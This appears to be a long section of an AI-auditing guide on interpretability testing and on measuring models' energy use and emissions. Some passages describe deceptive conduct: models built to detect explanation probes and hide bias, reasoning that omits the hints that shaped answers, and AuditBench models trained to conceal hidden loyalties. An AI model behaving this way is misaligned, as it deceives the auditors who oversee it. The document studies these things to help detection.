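Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation can't match an opaque model everywhere, or it could replace the model. One that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%. Even an explanation that reproduces the model's predictions can get the reasons for them wrong. ProPublica's journalists fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and found that it depended on race, but COMPAS itself may use only inputs correlated with race, not race itself. Complicated models also make data-entry errors more likely. If clerks enter more than 130 answers per defendant and get 1% of them wrong, over half of defendants will have at least one error.

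The most disputed part of Rudin's argument is her claim that readable models are usually as accurate as opaque ones on tables of meaningful inputs. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while understanding the results and correcting the data brought significant improvements. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a similar finding by the statistician David Hand, who showed that simple models often reach over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. A later survey by Rudin and others, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), extends the claim to images.

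Recent results on tabular data mostly support the view that interpretable models can be about as accurate as opaque ones. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen ill person a higher score than a healthy one. An explainable boosting machine, which is interpretable, had an AUC of 0.8430, and the best opaque model had 0.8440. The interpretable model took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while the best opaque model took 19 minutes. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) studied additive models more widely in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, describe that study's findings as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

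Billa and colleagues tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. They included no opaque models, so their study doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by using a readable method instead, but it does show that the choice of readable method matters. Explainable boosting machines did best overall. In yes-or-no tasks, the other methods had no consistent ranking, and the characteristics of a dataset did not predict which would do best. Poor results from one decision tree therefore don't show that a task needs an opaque model.

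Some interpretable models are less accurate than opaque ones. In *XNNTab* (2025), a neural network designed to be interpretable did better than the other interpretable models on nearly every dataset. It matched XGBoost, an opaque model made of many decision trees, on two datasets and did slightly worse on three.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, found that interpretable models performed slightly worse than opaque ones on public datasets. Four kinds of opaque model had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model and 0.883 for a linear one. They then built a predictor only from SHAP's explanations of the opaque models, and it reached 0.895. They take this as a point in favour of opaque models with explanations, since the user keeps the extra accuracy and sees nearly as much as an additive model would show.

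But the same numbers also support Rudin's argument. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the opaque models' remaining advantage to interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. Explanations that add up one effect per input can't convey interactions, so they cover only what a readable model could have done anyway and leave out the reason for choosing the opaque one.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) offers a different reply to the critics. Doctors' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements, but people still rely on those explanations. Scientists also learn from idealised models that are literally false. On this view, an explanation needs to help its users, and experiments with people are needed to test whether it does.

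Rudin's more modest policy proposal seems right for an audit, whichever side is correct. It would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The organisation can then decide whether any gain in accuracy justifies using the opaque model.

### A faithfulness test, worked through

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels of testing. Researchers can study real users doing the real task, study people doing a simplified task, or calculate a score without involving anyone. Most faithfulness tests are calculations, and the simplest is to remove inputs and see how the model's output changes.

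Suppose a model predicts with high confidence that a patient is ill, and an explanation gives an importance score to each of three blood values. Auditors replace each value in turn with its average from the training data and record how far the model's confidence falls.

| | Importance in the explanation | Fall in confidence when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Iron | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| White cells | 0.3 | 0.30 |
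| Sodium | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The importances differ from their mean by 0.167, −0.033 and −0.133, and the falls differ from their mean by −0.05, 0.15 and −0.10. Multiplying the pairs gives −0.0083, −0.0050 and 0.0133, which add up to zero, so the correlation is zero. By this measure, the explanation carries no information about how much the model relied on each value, even though a doctor may find it quite plausible that iron mattered most.

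Three inputs are too few to judge the explanation, so auditors would repeat the test on hundreds of patients. Another measure gives a more favourable result. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.5, because the explanation correctly puts sodium last. The clinic's pass mark uses a cruder version of the test, comparing the effect of removing the top-ranked value with that of removing a random one. For this patient, removing iron would have a larger effect than removing sodium but a smaller one than removing white cells. If the random value is always one of the others, an explanation that ranked values at random would succeed about half the time.

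If two blood values carry the same information, removing either one may leave the model's output unchanged, even though the model relies on both. Faithfulness correlation, a standard metric, therefore removes random groups of inputs and compares each group's total importance with the change in the output.

Selbæk and Hammer propose rebuilding the model's predictions from the explanation and measuring how much of the variation in the original predictions the rebuilt ones reproduce. SHAP reproduced 80% on average and LIME 54%. Allowing the importances to be rescaled raised the figures to 82% and 76%, so LIME captured much of the pattern in the importances but understated their size.

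### Do the metrics work?

Selbæk and Hammer also tested the metrics by damaging explanations of real models. They either added random noise or shuffled each input's effects among its values, so that the effect of high blood pressure might be assigned to low blood pressure. Then they counted how often each metric rated the intact explanation above the damaged one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

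| Metric | What it measures | Right with mild noise | Right with shuffled effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Match between importance and the effect of removal | 94% | 99.8% |
| Rebuilt predictions | Share of the model's variation reproduced | 93% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | Change in the explanation when inputs change slightly | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | Error in predicting the effect of small random changes | 76% | 35% |
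| Sparseness | Concentration of importance on few inputs | 37% | 29% |
| Complexity | Spread of importance over many inputs | 34% | 28% |

The two simplicity metrics gave the damaged explanation a better score than the original most of the time. Noise tends to inflate the importance of whichever input it hits, which makes the explanation look more focused. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that their way of damaging explanations may suit some metrics, including their own, better than others, but that doesn't justify scoring shuffled effects above real ones. Simplicity is still worth reporting, since nobody can use an explanation with 57 inputs, but it isn't evidence that the explanation is true.

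The stability of explanations is also easy to misread. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) kept a classifier fixed and changed one input, age, from a number to a set of age bands. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. For 45% to 94% of people, depending on the bands, SHAP's importances shifted substantially while the prediction stayed the same. LIME appeared more stable only because its results varied so much between identical runs that the variation hid the effect of the bands. It was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP. The ranking of inputs hardly changed, so auditors can trust the order of importance more than the exact values. They should run each explanation several times to measure its normal variation before attributing a change to anything else.

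A perfectly stable explanation can also be useless, for example if it always names age first. Auditors can catch this by replacing the model's weights with random numbers and producing the explanation again. If it looks much the same, it can't have depended on what the model had learned. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Julius Adebayo and others in which explanation methods produced intuitively reassuring results even for untrained models. Rudin notes that heat maps laid over images tend to highlight edges, which are there whatever the model has learned. *XAI-Units* (2025) instead uses hand-built models, so the tester knows in advance how they work and what the right explanation is.

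### Explanations that disagree or conceal

Explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites work by Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four benchmarks and found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people treat as interchangeable.

Methods can disagree even when none of them is broken. In the example with blood values A and B, SHAP gives them 20 and 30 points. Removing each from the full record lowers the prediction by 30 and 40 points, and revealing each on its own raises it by 10 and 20. All three results are correct, but they measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* advises auditors to check first that the methods explain the same output, use the same inputs and treat missing values in the same way. Any disagreement that remains is worth investigating.

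*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) considers cases where the people giving and receiving an explanation have opposing interests, such as a lender and a rejected applicant. Even with simple datasets, one decision can have several defensible explanations, and the lender can pick the one that suits it. The paper concludes that after-the-fact explanations are of very limited use in such disputes.

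A developer can go further and build a model to deceive the explanation method. LIME and Kernel SHAP test models on artificial inputs that often look unlike real ones. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a biased model can be designed to detect such inputs and make unbiased predictions on them, so that the protected trait doesn't appear in the explanation. Auditors should therefore produce explanations themselves and never rely on them to rule out discrimination. The fairness tests that change the trait in real records or compare error rates between groups are harder to fool because they use the model's behaviour on realistic cases.

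### Whether people decide better

Hatherley and colleagues collect evidence from human studies, and the results are mixed. In a 2024 study by Julian Senoner and others, radiologists who used a model to help find lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the model also marked the areas that had influenced its prediction. They were also more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. In 2021, Wang and Yin found that some explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input.

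Other studies found no benefit or even harm. Vered and colleagues (2023) reported that explanations did not reduce over-reliance on a model and sometimes increased it, and Jesus and colleagues (2021) found cases where people did worse with explanations than without. Eiband and colleagues (2019) gave some participants explanations that contained no information about the recommendation. These produced about as much trust as real ones, which is a good reason not to use reported trust to measure interpretability.

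A clinic could run its own test by randomly assigning cases to doctors who work alone, see the model's prediction, or see the prediction with an explanation. A useful fourth group would see the prediction with an empty explanation. The clinic should score the cases the model gets right separately from those it gets wrong. Suppose the model is right on 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. Without explanations, doctors follow it in 90% of the cases it gets right and 50% of those it gets wrong, so they get 860 cases right. With explanations, they follow it in 97% and 70%, and get 903 right. Their total improves, but they catch only 30 of the model's 100 mistakes instead of 50. If those mistakes are mostly missed illnesses, the explanations may have made care worse.

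### Written reasoning in language models

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before answering. It reads like an explanation and often improves the answer, but it isn't necessarily faithful to how the model reached that answer.

In the usual test, researchers ask a model a question with and without a hint that suggests a particular answer, pick out the cases where the hint changed the answer, and check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, cited in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models trained to reason acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

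If a model's stated reasoning doesn't mention a factor, that is therefore only weak evidence that the factor played no part. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that an applicant's sex influenced a decision. If the reasoning mentions sex in 20% of the cases where it mattered and in none of the others, finding no mention lowers the chance only to 44%.

Another test is to alter the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted errors. The answer often stayed the same, so it can't have depended on those written steps. Researchers have also examined models' internal activity. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recounts a case where a model got a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The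 written reasoning looked like an ordinary calculation, but the internal activity showed that the model had worked backwards, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that led to 4. Models also make mistakes in their written steps and correct them internally without changing the text.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when a task is so hard that the model needs the text to solve it. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that models depend more on their written steps when problems take more computation and when developers have trained them specifically to reason. A faithfulness score from easy quiz questions may therefore be a poor guide to how faithful a model's reasoning is when it plans a week of work, and vice versa.

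*Position* (2026), a paper on making language models consistent with themselves, describes what may be the most practical test for an audit. The tester changes the factor the model's reasoning named as decisive and checks whether the answer changes to match. If a model rejects a CV and cites the lack of a degree, auditors can add a degree and resubmit it. The test needs no access to the model's internals, and a failure is easy to explain to the people affected.

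### What looking inside a model can add

Interpretability researchers have tried to measure whether their tools help auditors. *AuditBench* (2026) consists of 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and not to reveal it when asked. An AI agent investigates the models with different sets of tools. Tools that examine a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only prompt the model and collect its answers, especially those that use other models to generate varied prompts. The agent's success also depended heavily on how the model had been trained to have the behaviour.

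*Would this change your answer?* (2026) scores tools by how much they help a second AI system predict a model's behaviour. It warns that artificially implanted behaviours may not represent naturally arising ones well. This concern also applies to AuditBench.

Newer methods translate a model's internal activity into words. A natural language autoencoder, for example, writes a description from which another model tries to reconstruct the activity. Researchers score the description by how accurate the reconstruction is, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a good score doesn't make the description an explanation, just as a correct answer doesn't show that the reasoning given for it is sound. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) uses internal activity to detect unfaithful reasoning, on the hypothesis that meaning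 develops differently inside the model when the reasoning is faithful. For now, auditors with access to a model's internals can use these tools to find possible problems, such as a model responding to an applicant's nationality, and then check them by changing the input.

### A score for a pair

Interpretability is the hardest of the five dimensions to compare across models because a score depends on both the model and the explanation method. Selbæk and Hammer report 80% for SHAP and 54% for LIME on the same models. An auditor who explained one model with SHAP and another with LIME could easily mistake such a gap for a difference between the models.

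Using the same explanation method for every candidate model solves only part of the problem. A low score can mean that the method works badly or that the model relies on interactions that this kind of explanation can't convey. A readable model serves as its own explanation, so it is perfectly faithful, but its faithfulness score doesn't measure whether people can follow it. Its length isn't comparable with the other scores either. Billa and colleagues compare simplicity only within a family of models, counting coefficients in linear models and branching points in trees, because they know of no consistent way to compare it across families. A comparison of 326 models, discussed later, leaves out explainability.

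For each opaque model, auditors can report the explanation method, its settings and its score, and check the score against a set minimum instead of ranking the models. If interpretability will decide which model is chosen, they can show the same people the same cases with each model and its explanation, and count how many of the model's errors those people catch. This allows a direct comparison between a rule list and a neural network, though the result holds only for people like those who took part.

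## Measuring efficiency, energy use and emissions

Published energy figures can differ widely even for a single model, so auditors may not be able to compare two models by looking up their figures. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares two measurements of Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta. One gave about 580 prompts per kilowatt-hour (kWh), or 1.7 watt-hours (Wh) per prompt, and the other gave about 3,600 prompts per kWh, or 0.28 Wh per prompt. Both may be correct, because they counted different equipment and the equipment was busy to different degrees.

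Two papers published in 2020 did much to raise researchers' concern about efficiency and energy use. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Modern Deep Learning Research* (Strubell et al., 2020) drew attention to the energy used to train models, and *Green AI* (Schwartz et al., 2020) argued for judging models by their efficiency as well as their accuracy. Attention has since moved towards the energy used to run them. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (Chung, Liu et al., 2025) cites reports that running models, rather than training them, makes up 80–90% of computing demand.

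### Six measures of efficiency

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | The model's weights | How many of them each answer uses, and how often |
| Arithmetic operations | Additions and multiplications per answer | Time and energy spent moving data |
| Memory | Space for the model and its working data | How long the hardware runs |
| Latency | Time from request to answer | How many requests the machine handles at once |
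| Throughput | Answers per second | How long each user waits |
| Price per task | What the customer pays for a finished task | What the task costs the seller |

Parameter count is the easiest efficiency measure to find, but it is often misleading. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the energy use of 46 generative models in 1,858 configurations. A model with 30 billion parameters used only 28% as much energy per token (a word or part of a word) as one with 32 billion. The 30-billion-parameter model is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters, about 3 billion, for each token.

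The number of active parameters doesn't reliably predict energy use. A model with 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active, used more energy than an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model because it needs several processors just to hold all its parameters. In image generators, the number of processing steps also affects energy use. One with 1.5 billion parameters and 50 steps used more energy than one with 8.1 billion parameters and 28 steps.

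Counting arithmetic operations is useful for comparing designs because the count doesn't depend on the machine. But the count alone doesn't determine running time or energy use, because a processor can spend much of its time waiting for data from memory, and its power varies with the kind of work. In the 2025 benchmark, Llama 3.1 70B drew far less than the maximum power of its graphics processors, while an image generator drew close to the maximum.

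Memory affects energy use because it limits the batch size, the number of requests a machine can process together. Microsoft's Phi-3 Small has nearly twice as many parameters as Phi-3 Mini, but Mini needs three times as much memory to store its intermediate results for each text. Small can therefore use less energy per request at large batch sizes.

Latency and throughput can move in opposite directions. Suppose a server takes one second to answer one request and draws 300 watts while doing so. If it processes eight requests together, it takes two seconds and draws 400 watts. Each user now waits twice as long, but throughput rises from one answer a second to four, and energy falls from 300 joules per answer to 100. Chung and colleagues measured savings of this size on real models in 2026, with larger batches cutting the energy per token by a factor of three to five. (The batch size can even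 decide whether an 8-bit model uses more or less energy than its 16-bit original.)

Faster training can take more energy. Tschand, Rajan and colleagues (2024) report in *MLPerf Power* that using 64 times as many processors cut training time by 93% but raised energy use 3.8-fold.

### Why a price needs a date

The cost of completing a task depends on the price per token, the number of tokens the model writes and how often it succeeds. Suppose one model costs $2 per million tokens and writes 10,000 of them for a typical task, while another costs $5 per million and writes 2,000. The first costs 2 cents per task and the second 1 cent, even though the second has the higher price per token. If the second succeeds only half the time, each success also costs 2 cents, plus the cost of spotting the failures.

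Prices go out of date quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

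The estimate tracks the cheapest model that reaches a given score, so the price of any one model may not change. At the average rate, the cheapest suitable model of six months ago cost about 3.6 times as much as today's. An audit should therefore date every cost figure, and anyone reading an old one should get a new quote rather than divide by 13, because the rate varies too much. Roodman and Bye found that costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics, with the fastest falls just after a model first reached a score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another.

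A falling price doesn't prove that energy use is falling. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up, in which case part of the later price drop comes from smaller profit margins. A company can also sell below cost to win customers.

### Measuring energy in six steps

Power, in watts, is the rate at which a machine uses energy. One watt for one second is a joule, and 3,600 joules make a watt-hour. *From Single-Shot QA to Continuous Perception* (2026) describes a model that used 943 joules, or 0.262 Wh, for one answer, so a 50 Wh battery could supply at most 191 answers.

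To measure the energy a model uses, auditors can take these steps:

1. Fix the workload and the hardware.
2. State the measurement boundary, which is the list of equipment and activities that the figure includes.
3. Run the workload for at least a minute while reading the processor's energy counter or an external meter.
4. Measure the machine's idle power, and either subtract it or report it separately.
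5. Repeat the run several times and report the spread.
6. Divide the energy by the number of useful outputs.

A model can use far more energy on one task than on another. The 2026 study tested Qwen 3 32B, which can reason in writing before it answers. The model wrote an average of 627 tokens in ordinary conversation with reasoning off, and 7,035 on hard problems with reasoning on. The longer texts also took up more memory, so the machine could process fewer at once, which doubled the energy per token. Together, the two effects raised the energy per response from 95 joules to 2,192. An audit that reported only energy per token would have missed most of this increase.

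Hardware can change how models rank as well as their measured figures. Fischer (2025), in *Advancing the Sustainability of Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, notes that even relative comparisons between models change significantly across types of processor. In the 2026 study, Nvidia's newer B200 processor used less energy than its older H100 in 63 of 72 language-model comparisons, with a median saving of 35%, but it used more in a few cases. The clinic in the earlier examples should therefore test the candidate models on its own computer.

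Measured energy use depends on the measurement boundary, which can be as narrow as one chip. Elsworth and colleagues at Google found that the median text prompt in the company's Gemini app used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. The specialised processors used 0.14 Wh of this, the ordinary processors and memory beside them 0.06 Wh, machines on standby for busy periods 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other building overhead 0.02 Wh. A narrower method, which counted only the specialised processors in Google's most efficient data centres, gave 0.10 Wh.

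Most modern processors have built-in energy counters or power sensors that software can read. *Can Adjusting Hyperparameters Lead to Green Deep Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used one tool to read the energy use of the main processor and memory, and another to record the graphics processor's power every second. Multiplying each power reading by the time until the next and adding the results gives the energy used. For example, readings of 200, 240 and 220 watts at one-second intervals give about 660 joules over three seconds.

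An external meter between the wall socket and the computer also measures the energy used by the fans and disks and lost in the power supply. MLPerf Power, an industry benchmark, requires an approved external analyser for most of its tests of models in use. A test that takes less than 60 seconds has to run in a loop until 60 seconds have passed.

Whether a measurement includes idle power can change how models compare. Suppose a computer draws 60 watts when it is doing nothing. Model A answers in 10 seconds at 160 watts, using 1,600 joules, and Model B in 20 seconds at 120 watts, using 2,400. Subtracting idle power leaves 1,000 joules for A and 1,200 for B, so A's advantage shrinks from 33% to 17%. The lower figures are right if the computer would have been on anyway, and the higher ones if somebody switched it on for the model. *From Single-Shot QA to Continuous Perception* includes idle power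 on the grounds that it is a constant that cancels out when comparing models. However, the same idle wattage adds more joules to a slower model's total, so it cancels out only between models that take equally long.

Measuring energy per correct answer instead of per answer can change which model ranks as more efficient. If one model uses 200 Wh for 1,000 requests and gets 800 right, it uses 0.20 Wh per answer and 0.25 Wh per correct answer. A second model that uses 150 Wh for the same requests and gets 500 right uses 0.15 Wh per answer but 0.30 Wh per correct answer. For tasks where a wrong answer has no value, energy per correct answer is usually the better measure, though it doesn't include any harm the wrong answers do.

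### What software estimates leave out

Many researchers use CodeCarbon, a free program that tracks energy use while other software runs. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) gives its formula as

energy = (graphics processor + main processor + estimated memory) × building overhead

CodeCarbon reads the two processor figures from the hardware's own counters when it can. When it can't, it assumes the hardware is running at 50% of its rated power, as *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (2026) explains. Rated power is the maximum heat the cooling system is designed to remove. A processor rated at 300 watts would count as 150 watts whether it was nearly idle or at full load. Auditors should check which method the program used, because comparing a measured figure with an assumed one is of little use.

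*Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) used CodeCarbon's "process" mode, which estimates the power used by one program instead of the whole machine. This gives a consistent basis for comparing agents but may understate the total.

Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, compared such estimates with readings from a plug-in meter that costs less than €10. A camera photographed the meter's display at the start and end of each test, and a program read the numbers. Fischer ran 30 image classifiers and 20 language models on one workstation, three times each. CodeCarbon's figures reflected the measured differences between models but were consistently 20–30% too low.

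That error is large enough to change whether a model passes. The clinic allows 100 Wh per 1,000 patients for the whole computer. A CodeCarbon reading of 80 Wh appears to meet this limit, but if it is 20–30% too low, the true figure is between 100 and 114 Wh. The clinic could measure a few runs with both methods and use the ratio to correct the rest, or use the meter for every run.

Fischer also tested a cruder method, which multiplies running time by the processor's rated power. Its estimates were up to 40% too high for small models and up to 40% too low for large ones. In the 2025 ML.ENERGY results, however, rated power nearly always gave too high a figure, by as much as 4.1 times. The results probably differ because ML.ENERGY compared the estimate with the power drawn by the graphics processor alone, which seldom reaches its maximum. Fischer compared it with the power drawn by the whole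 computer, which reached 534 watts with the largest model, while the estimate was based on 300 watts.

The errors were far larger when models ran on the main processor instead of the graphics processor. In the most extreme case, CodeCarbon was wrong by 5,225 joules on the main processor and 12 on the graphics processor for the same 1,000 images. But these are absolute errors, and the slower runs on the main processor used more energy, so they don't show how the percentage errors compare. Fischer's results also come from a single workstation. On the small computer board in *From Single-Shot QA to Continuous Perception*, the graphics processor drew 29.7 watts and the main processor 8.1 in one phase of the work, so measuring only the graphics processor would have missed about a fifth of their combined power.

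### From energy to emissions

Emissions from electricity follow a simple formula:

emissions = energy × building overhead × carbon intensity

The overhead is the building's total energy use divided by the amount that reaches the computers. Google's data centres average 1.09, so cooling and other losses add 9%. Carbon intensity is the number of grams of CO2-equivalent emitted per kilowatt-hour. Suppose an audit's test runs use 0.181 kWh. Before overhead, that causes about 10.7 grams of emissions on a grid with an intensity of 59 g/kWh, and about 59 grams at 328 g/kWh. With Google's overhead, the figures become 11.6 and 64.7 grams. (CodeCarbon's formula already includes the overhead, so auditors who use it should check that they don't multiply by it twice.)

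Running a model on a different grid can change its emissions without changing its energy use, so emissions are a poor way to compare models that different teams have tested in different places. At one site with a fixed carbon intensity, emissions rank models in the same order as energy use does, which is why *Engineering Sustainable Agents* leaves them out of its results. An audit should report the energy used, the grid's carbon intensity and the date of that intensity figure, so that readers elsewhere can calculate emissions for their own grid.

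Carbon intensity can also be measured in two ways. The location-based figure describes the local grid, while the market-based figure credits a company for the clean energy it buys. In 2024, Google's location-based figure was 345 g/kWh and its market-based figure was 94 g/kWh. Elsworth and colleagues use the market-based figure to estimate emissions of 0.03 grams for the median Gemini prompt, including 0.01 grams from making the hardware and other direct emissions. With the location-based figure, the total would be about 0.09 grams. Both are legitimate if labelled, but the location-based total is closer to the emissions a customer without Google's energy contracts would cause by running a similar model on the same grids.

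Manufacturing hardware also produces emissions, which electricity meters don't record. Auditors include them by dividing the emissions from making a machine by the work it does in its lifetime, so a machine that is idle half the time has about twice the manufacturing emissions per answer as one in constant use. Google estimates water use from energy use, at 1.15 litres evaporated for cooling per kilowatt-hour, which gives 0.26 millilitres for the median prompt. Water use matters more in dry regions, so an audit should also state where the water is used.

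### When expensive training pays off

A model that takes more energy to train may use less per query. Suppose Model P takes 1,000 kWh to train and 0.2 Wh per query, while Model Q takes 100 kWh and 0.5 Wh. The number of queries at which their totals are equal is the difference in training energy divided by the difference per query:

(1,000,000 − 100,000) Wh / (0.5 − 0.2) Wh = 3,000,000

| Queries | Model P, total kWh | Model Q, total kWh |
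|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,200 | 600 |
| 3 million | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 10 million | 3,000 | 5,100 |

A clinic with 100 patients a day would need 82 years to reach 3 million queries, so it should choose Q if the models differ only in energy use. A popular chatbot might reach that number within a day. If the developers retrain both models every year, P has to answer 3 million queries each year to make up for the extra energy used to train it.

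Measurements of training energy should include failed and discarded runs. Wang and colleagues trained 375 models to see how settings such as the learning rate affect energy use, and found that some changes saved energy without reducing accuracy. In one example, a lower learning rate saved about 1.6 kilojoules per training run, less than half a watt-hour. A developer would have to reuse such a setting many times to save as much energy as was spent finding it.

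*Choosing an energy-efficient software architecture for building system diagnostic support* (2026) describes a real case in which the best choice of model depends on how often it runs. The models look for faults in buildings' technical systems. Catching faults early can save energy, but running the models also uses it. For single-family houses, a language model trained further for the task saved the most energy overall when it ran every five to ten minutes, but much simpler models did better when run every minute. In one comparison, the language model without the extra training came last because it missed too many faults and still used a lot of energy.

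### Benchmarks and company figures

Several organisations publish energy figures, but they don't measure the same thing.

| | What it covers | What it counts | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Energy Score | Open models on one type of chip | Graphics processor | One request at a time |
| ML.ENERGY | Open models, with varied chips and settings | Graphics processor | Many requests at once |
| MLPerf Power | Computer systems on standard tasks | Whole system, without building overhead | A standard task, for at least 60 seconds |
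| Google | The Gemini app | Processors, memory, standby machines and building | Real traffic |
| Mistral | The Le Chat assistant | Life-cycle emissions and water | A reply of 400 tokens |

AI Energy Score, a public leaderboard, runs every model on Nvidia H100 processors. Hugging Face, which helps run the project, says in the documentation that this allows "apples-to-apples" comparisons. In one class of the December 2025 results, models used between 547 and 12,791 Wh per 1,000 queries, a 23-fold difference. The model that used the most energy has only 3 billion parameters.

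Fortune (2025) reports that the project's team tested 40 open models. Those that reasoned in writing used about 30 times as much energy on average as models without reasoning or with it switched off. The 2026 ML.ENERGY study found that problem solving with reasoning used 25 times as much energy as conversation without it. The two results are close, but the second compares different tasks as well as reasoning with no reasoning.

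Elsworth and colleagues object that handling one request at a time, as AI Energy Score does, is unlikely to represent a real service. That seems right for a company that serves millions of people, and ML.ENERGY is the better guide there because it uses the software that real services use and measures only while the server is fully busy. For a clinic that sends one request every few minutes, AI Energy Score's test may be more realistic. The ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Release* (2026) announced a third version of the ML.ENERGY leaderboard, with newer models and chips. Michigan Engineering (2026) says that the energy needs of open models vary by a factor of 300 on some tasks.

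MLPerf Power fixes the task and the required quality so that manufacturers can compare machines, and it measures the result in samples per joule. Tschand and colleagues argue against including building overhead, because it describes the data centre instead of the machine and they have no practical way to verify what each company reports. Leaving it out is sensible for comparing machines, but the figures then don't measure the environmental impact of running a model. For large training clusters, MLPerf Power relies on the owners' monitoring systems and allows estimates for network switches.

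Company figures can include standby machines and real traffic, which outsiders can't see. Google's median of 0.24 Wh per text prompt is probably the most fully documented of them, but it excludes training, outside networks and users' devices. Multiplying a median by the number of prompts can also badly underestimate total energy use. If 90 prompts use 0.2 Wh each and 10 use 5 Wh each, the median is 0.2 Wh but the mean is 0.68 Wh, so the median would give less than a third of the true total. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few energy-intensive prompts distort the mean. The median is reasonable for describing a typical user, but anyone estimating the service's total energy use needs the mean.

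Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) presents a life-cycle assessment of one of the French company's language models. Elsworth and colleagues report its estimates as 1.14 grams of CO2-equivalent and 45 millilitres of water for a 400-token reply. These are about 38 and 170 times Google's figures, but the two sets aren't directly comparable. Google's clean-energy purchases lower its reported emissions, its prompts may differ in length, and a life-cycle assessment can count stages that Google leaves out. Mistral calls its result a rough estimate, according to The Decoder.

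OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT prompt uses 0.34 Wh, but he didn't explain what the figure includes, so it can't be compared with the others. All these company figures are also old. Google's energy use per median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, so its present figure could be very different.

An auditor ranking two models should run both on the same machine with the same measurement boundary. Published figures can still help show whether the results are plausible. If a model of ordinary size seems to use 100 Wh for a short reply, someone has probably confused joules with watt-hours.

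### Does efficiency reduce total energy use?

Saving energy on each task may not reduce the total. If a new model needs 0.1 Wh per query instead of 0.5, but people send ten times as many queries, total energy use doubles. Economists call it a rebound effect when increased use offsets savings from efficiency, and the Jevons paradox when the total rises, after William Stanley Jevons, who described this for coal in the nineteenth century. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford examined the idea for AI in a 2025 paper, and CatalystNeuro's company blog post *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* applies it to spending on language models.

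Recent growth is consistent with the argument. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists estimates from November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year and that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing 4-fold a year. These figures measure capacity and spending, not electricity use. They also don't show how much of the growth came from lower costs, since people might have used far more AI anyway as it became more capable.

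Elsworth and colleagues reply that Google's emissions from electricity fell from 2023 to 2024 even though its electricity use grew, which they call an important decoupling. However, that fall is in market-based emissions. Google's market-based carbon intensity fell by 30% that year, from 135 to 94 g/kWh, while its location-based intensity fell by only 6%, from 366 to 345 g/kWh. If its electricity use grew by more than about 6%, its location-based emissions rose. The figures therefore show that clean-energy purchases can offset the effect of growing electricity use on a company's reported emissions, but not that efficient models reduce total electricity use.

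Auditors can't tell from testing a model how many more people will use it once it becomes cheaper. They can ask the organisation how many queries it expects in a year and limit total yearly energy use as well as energy per query. If use then grows tenfold, the organisation will exceed the yearly limit even though the model still meets the per-query limit.

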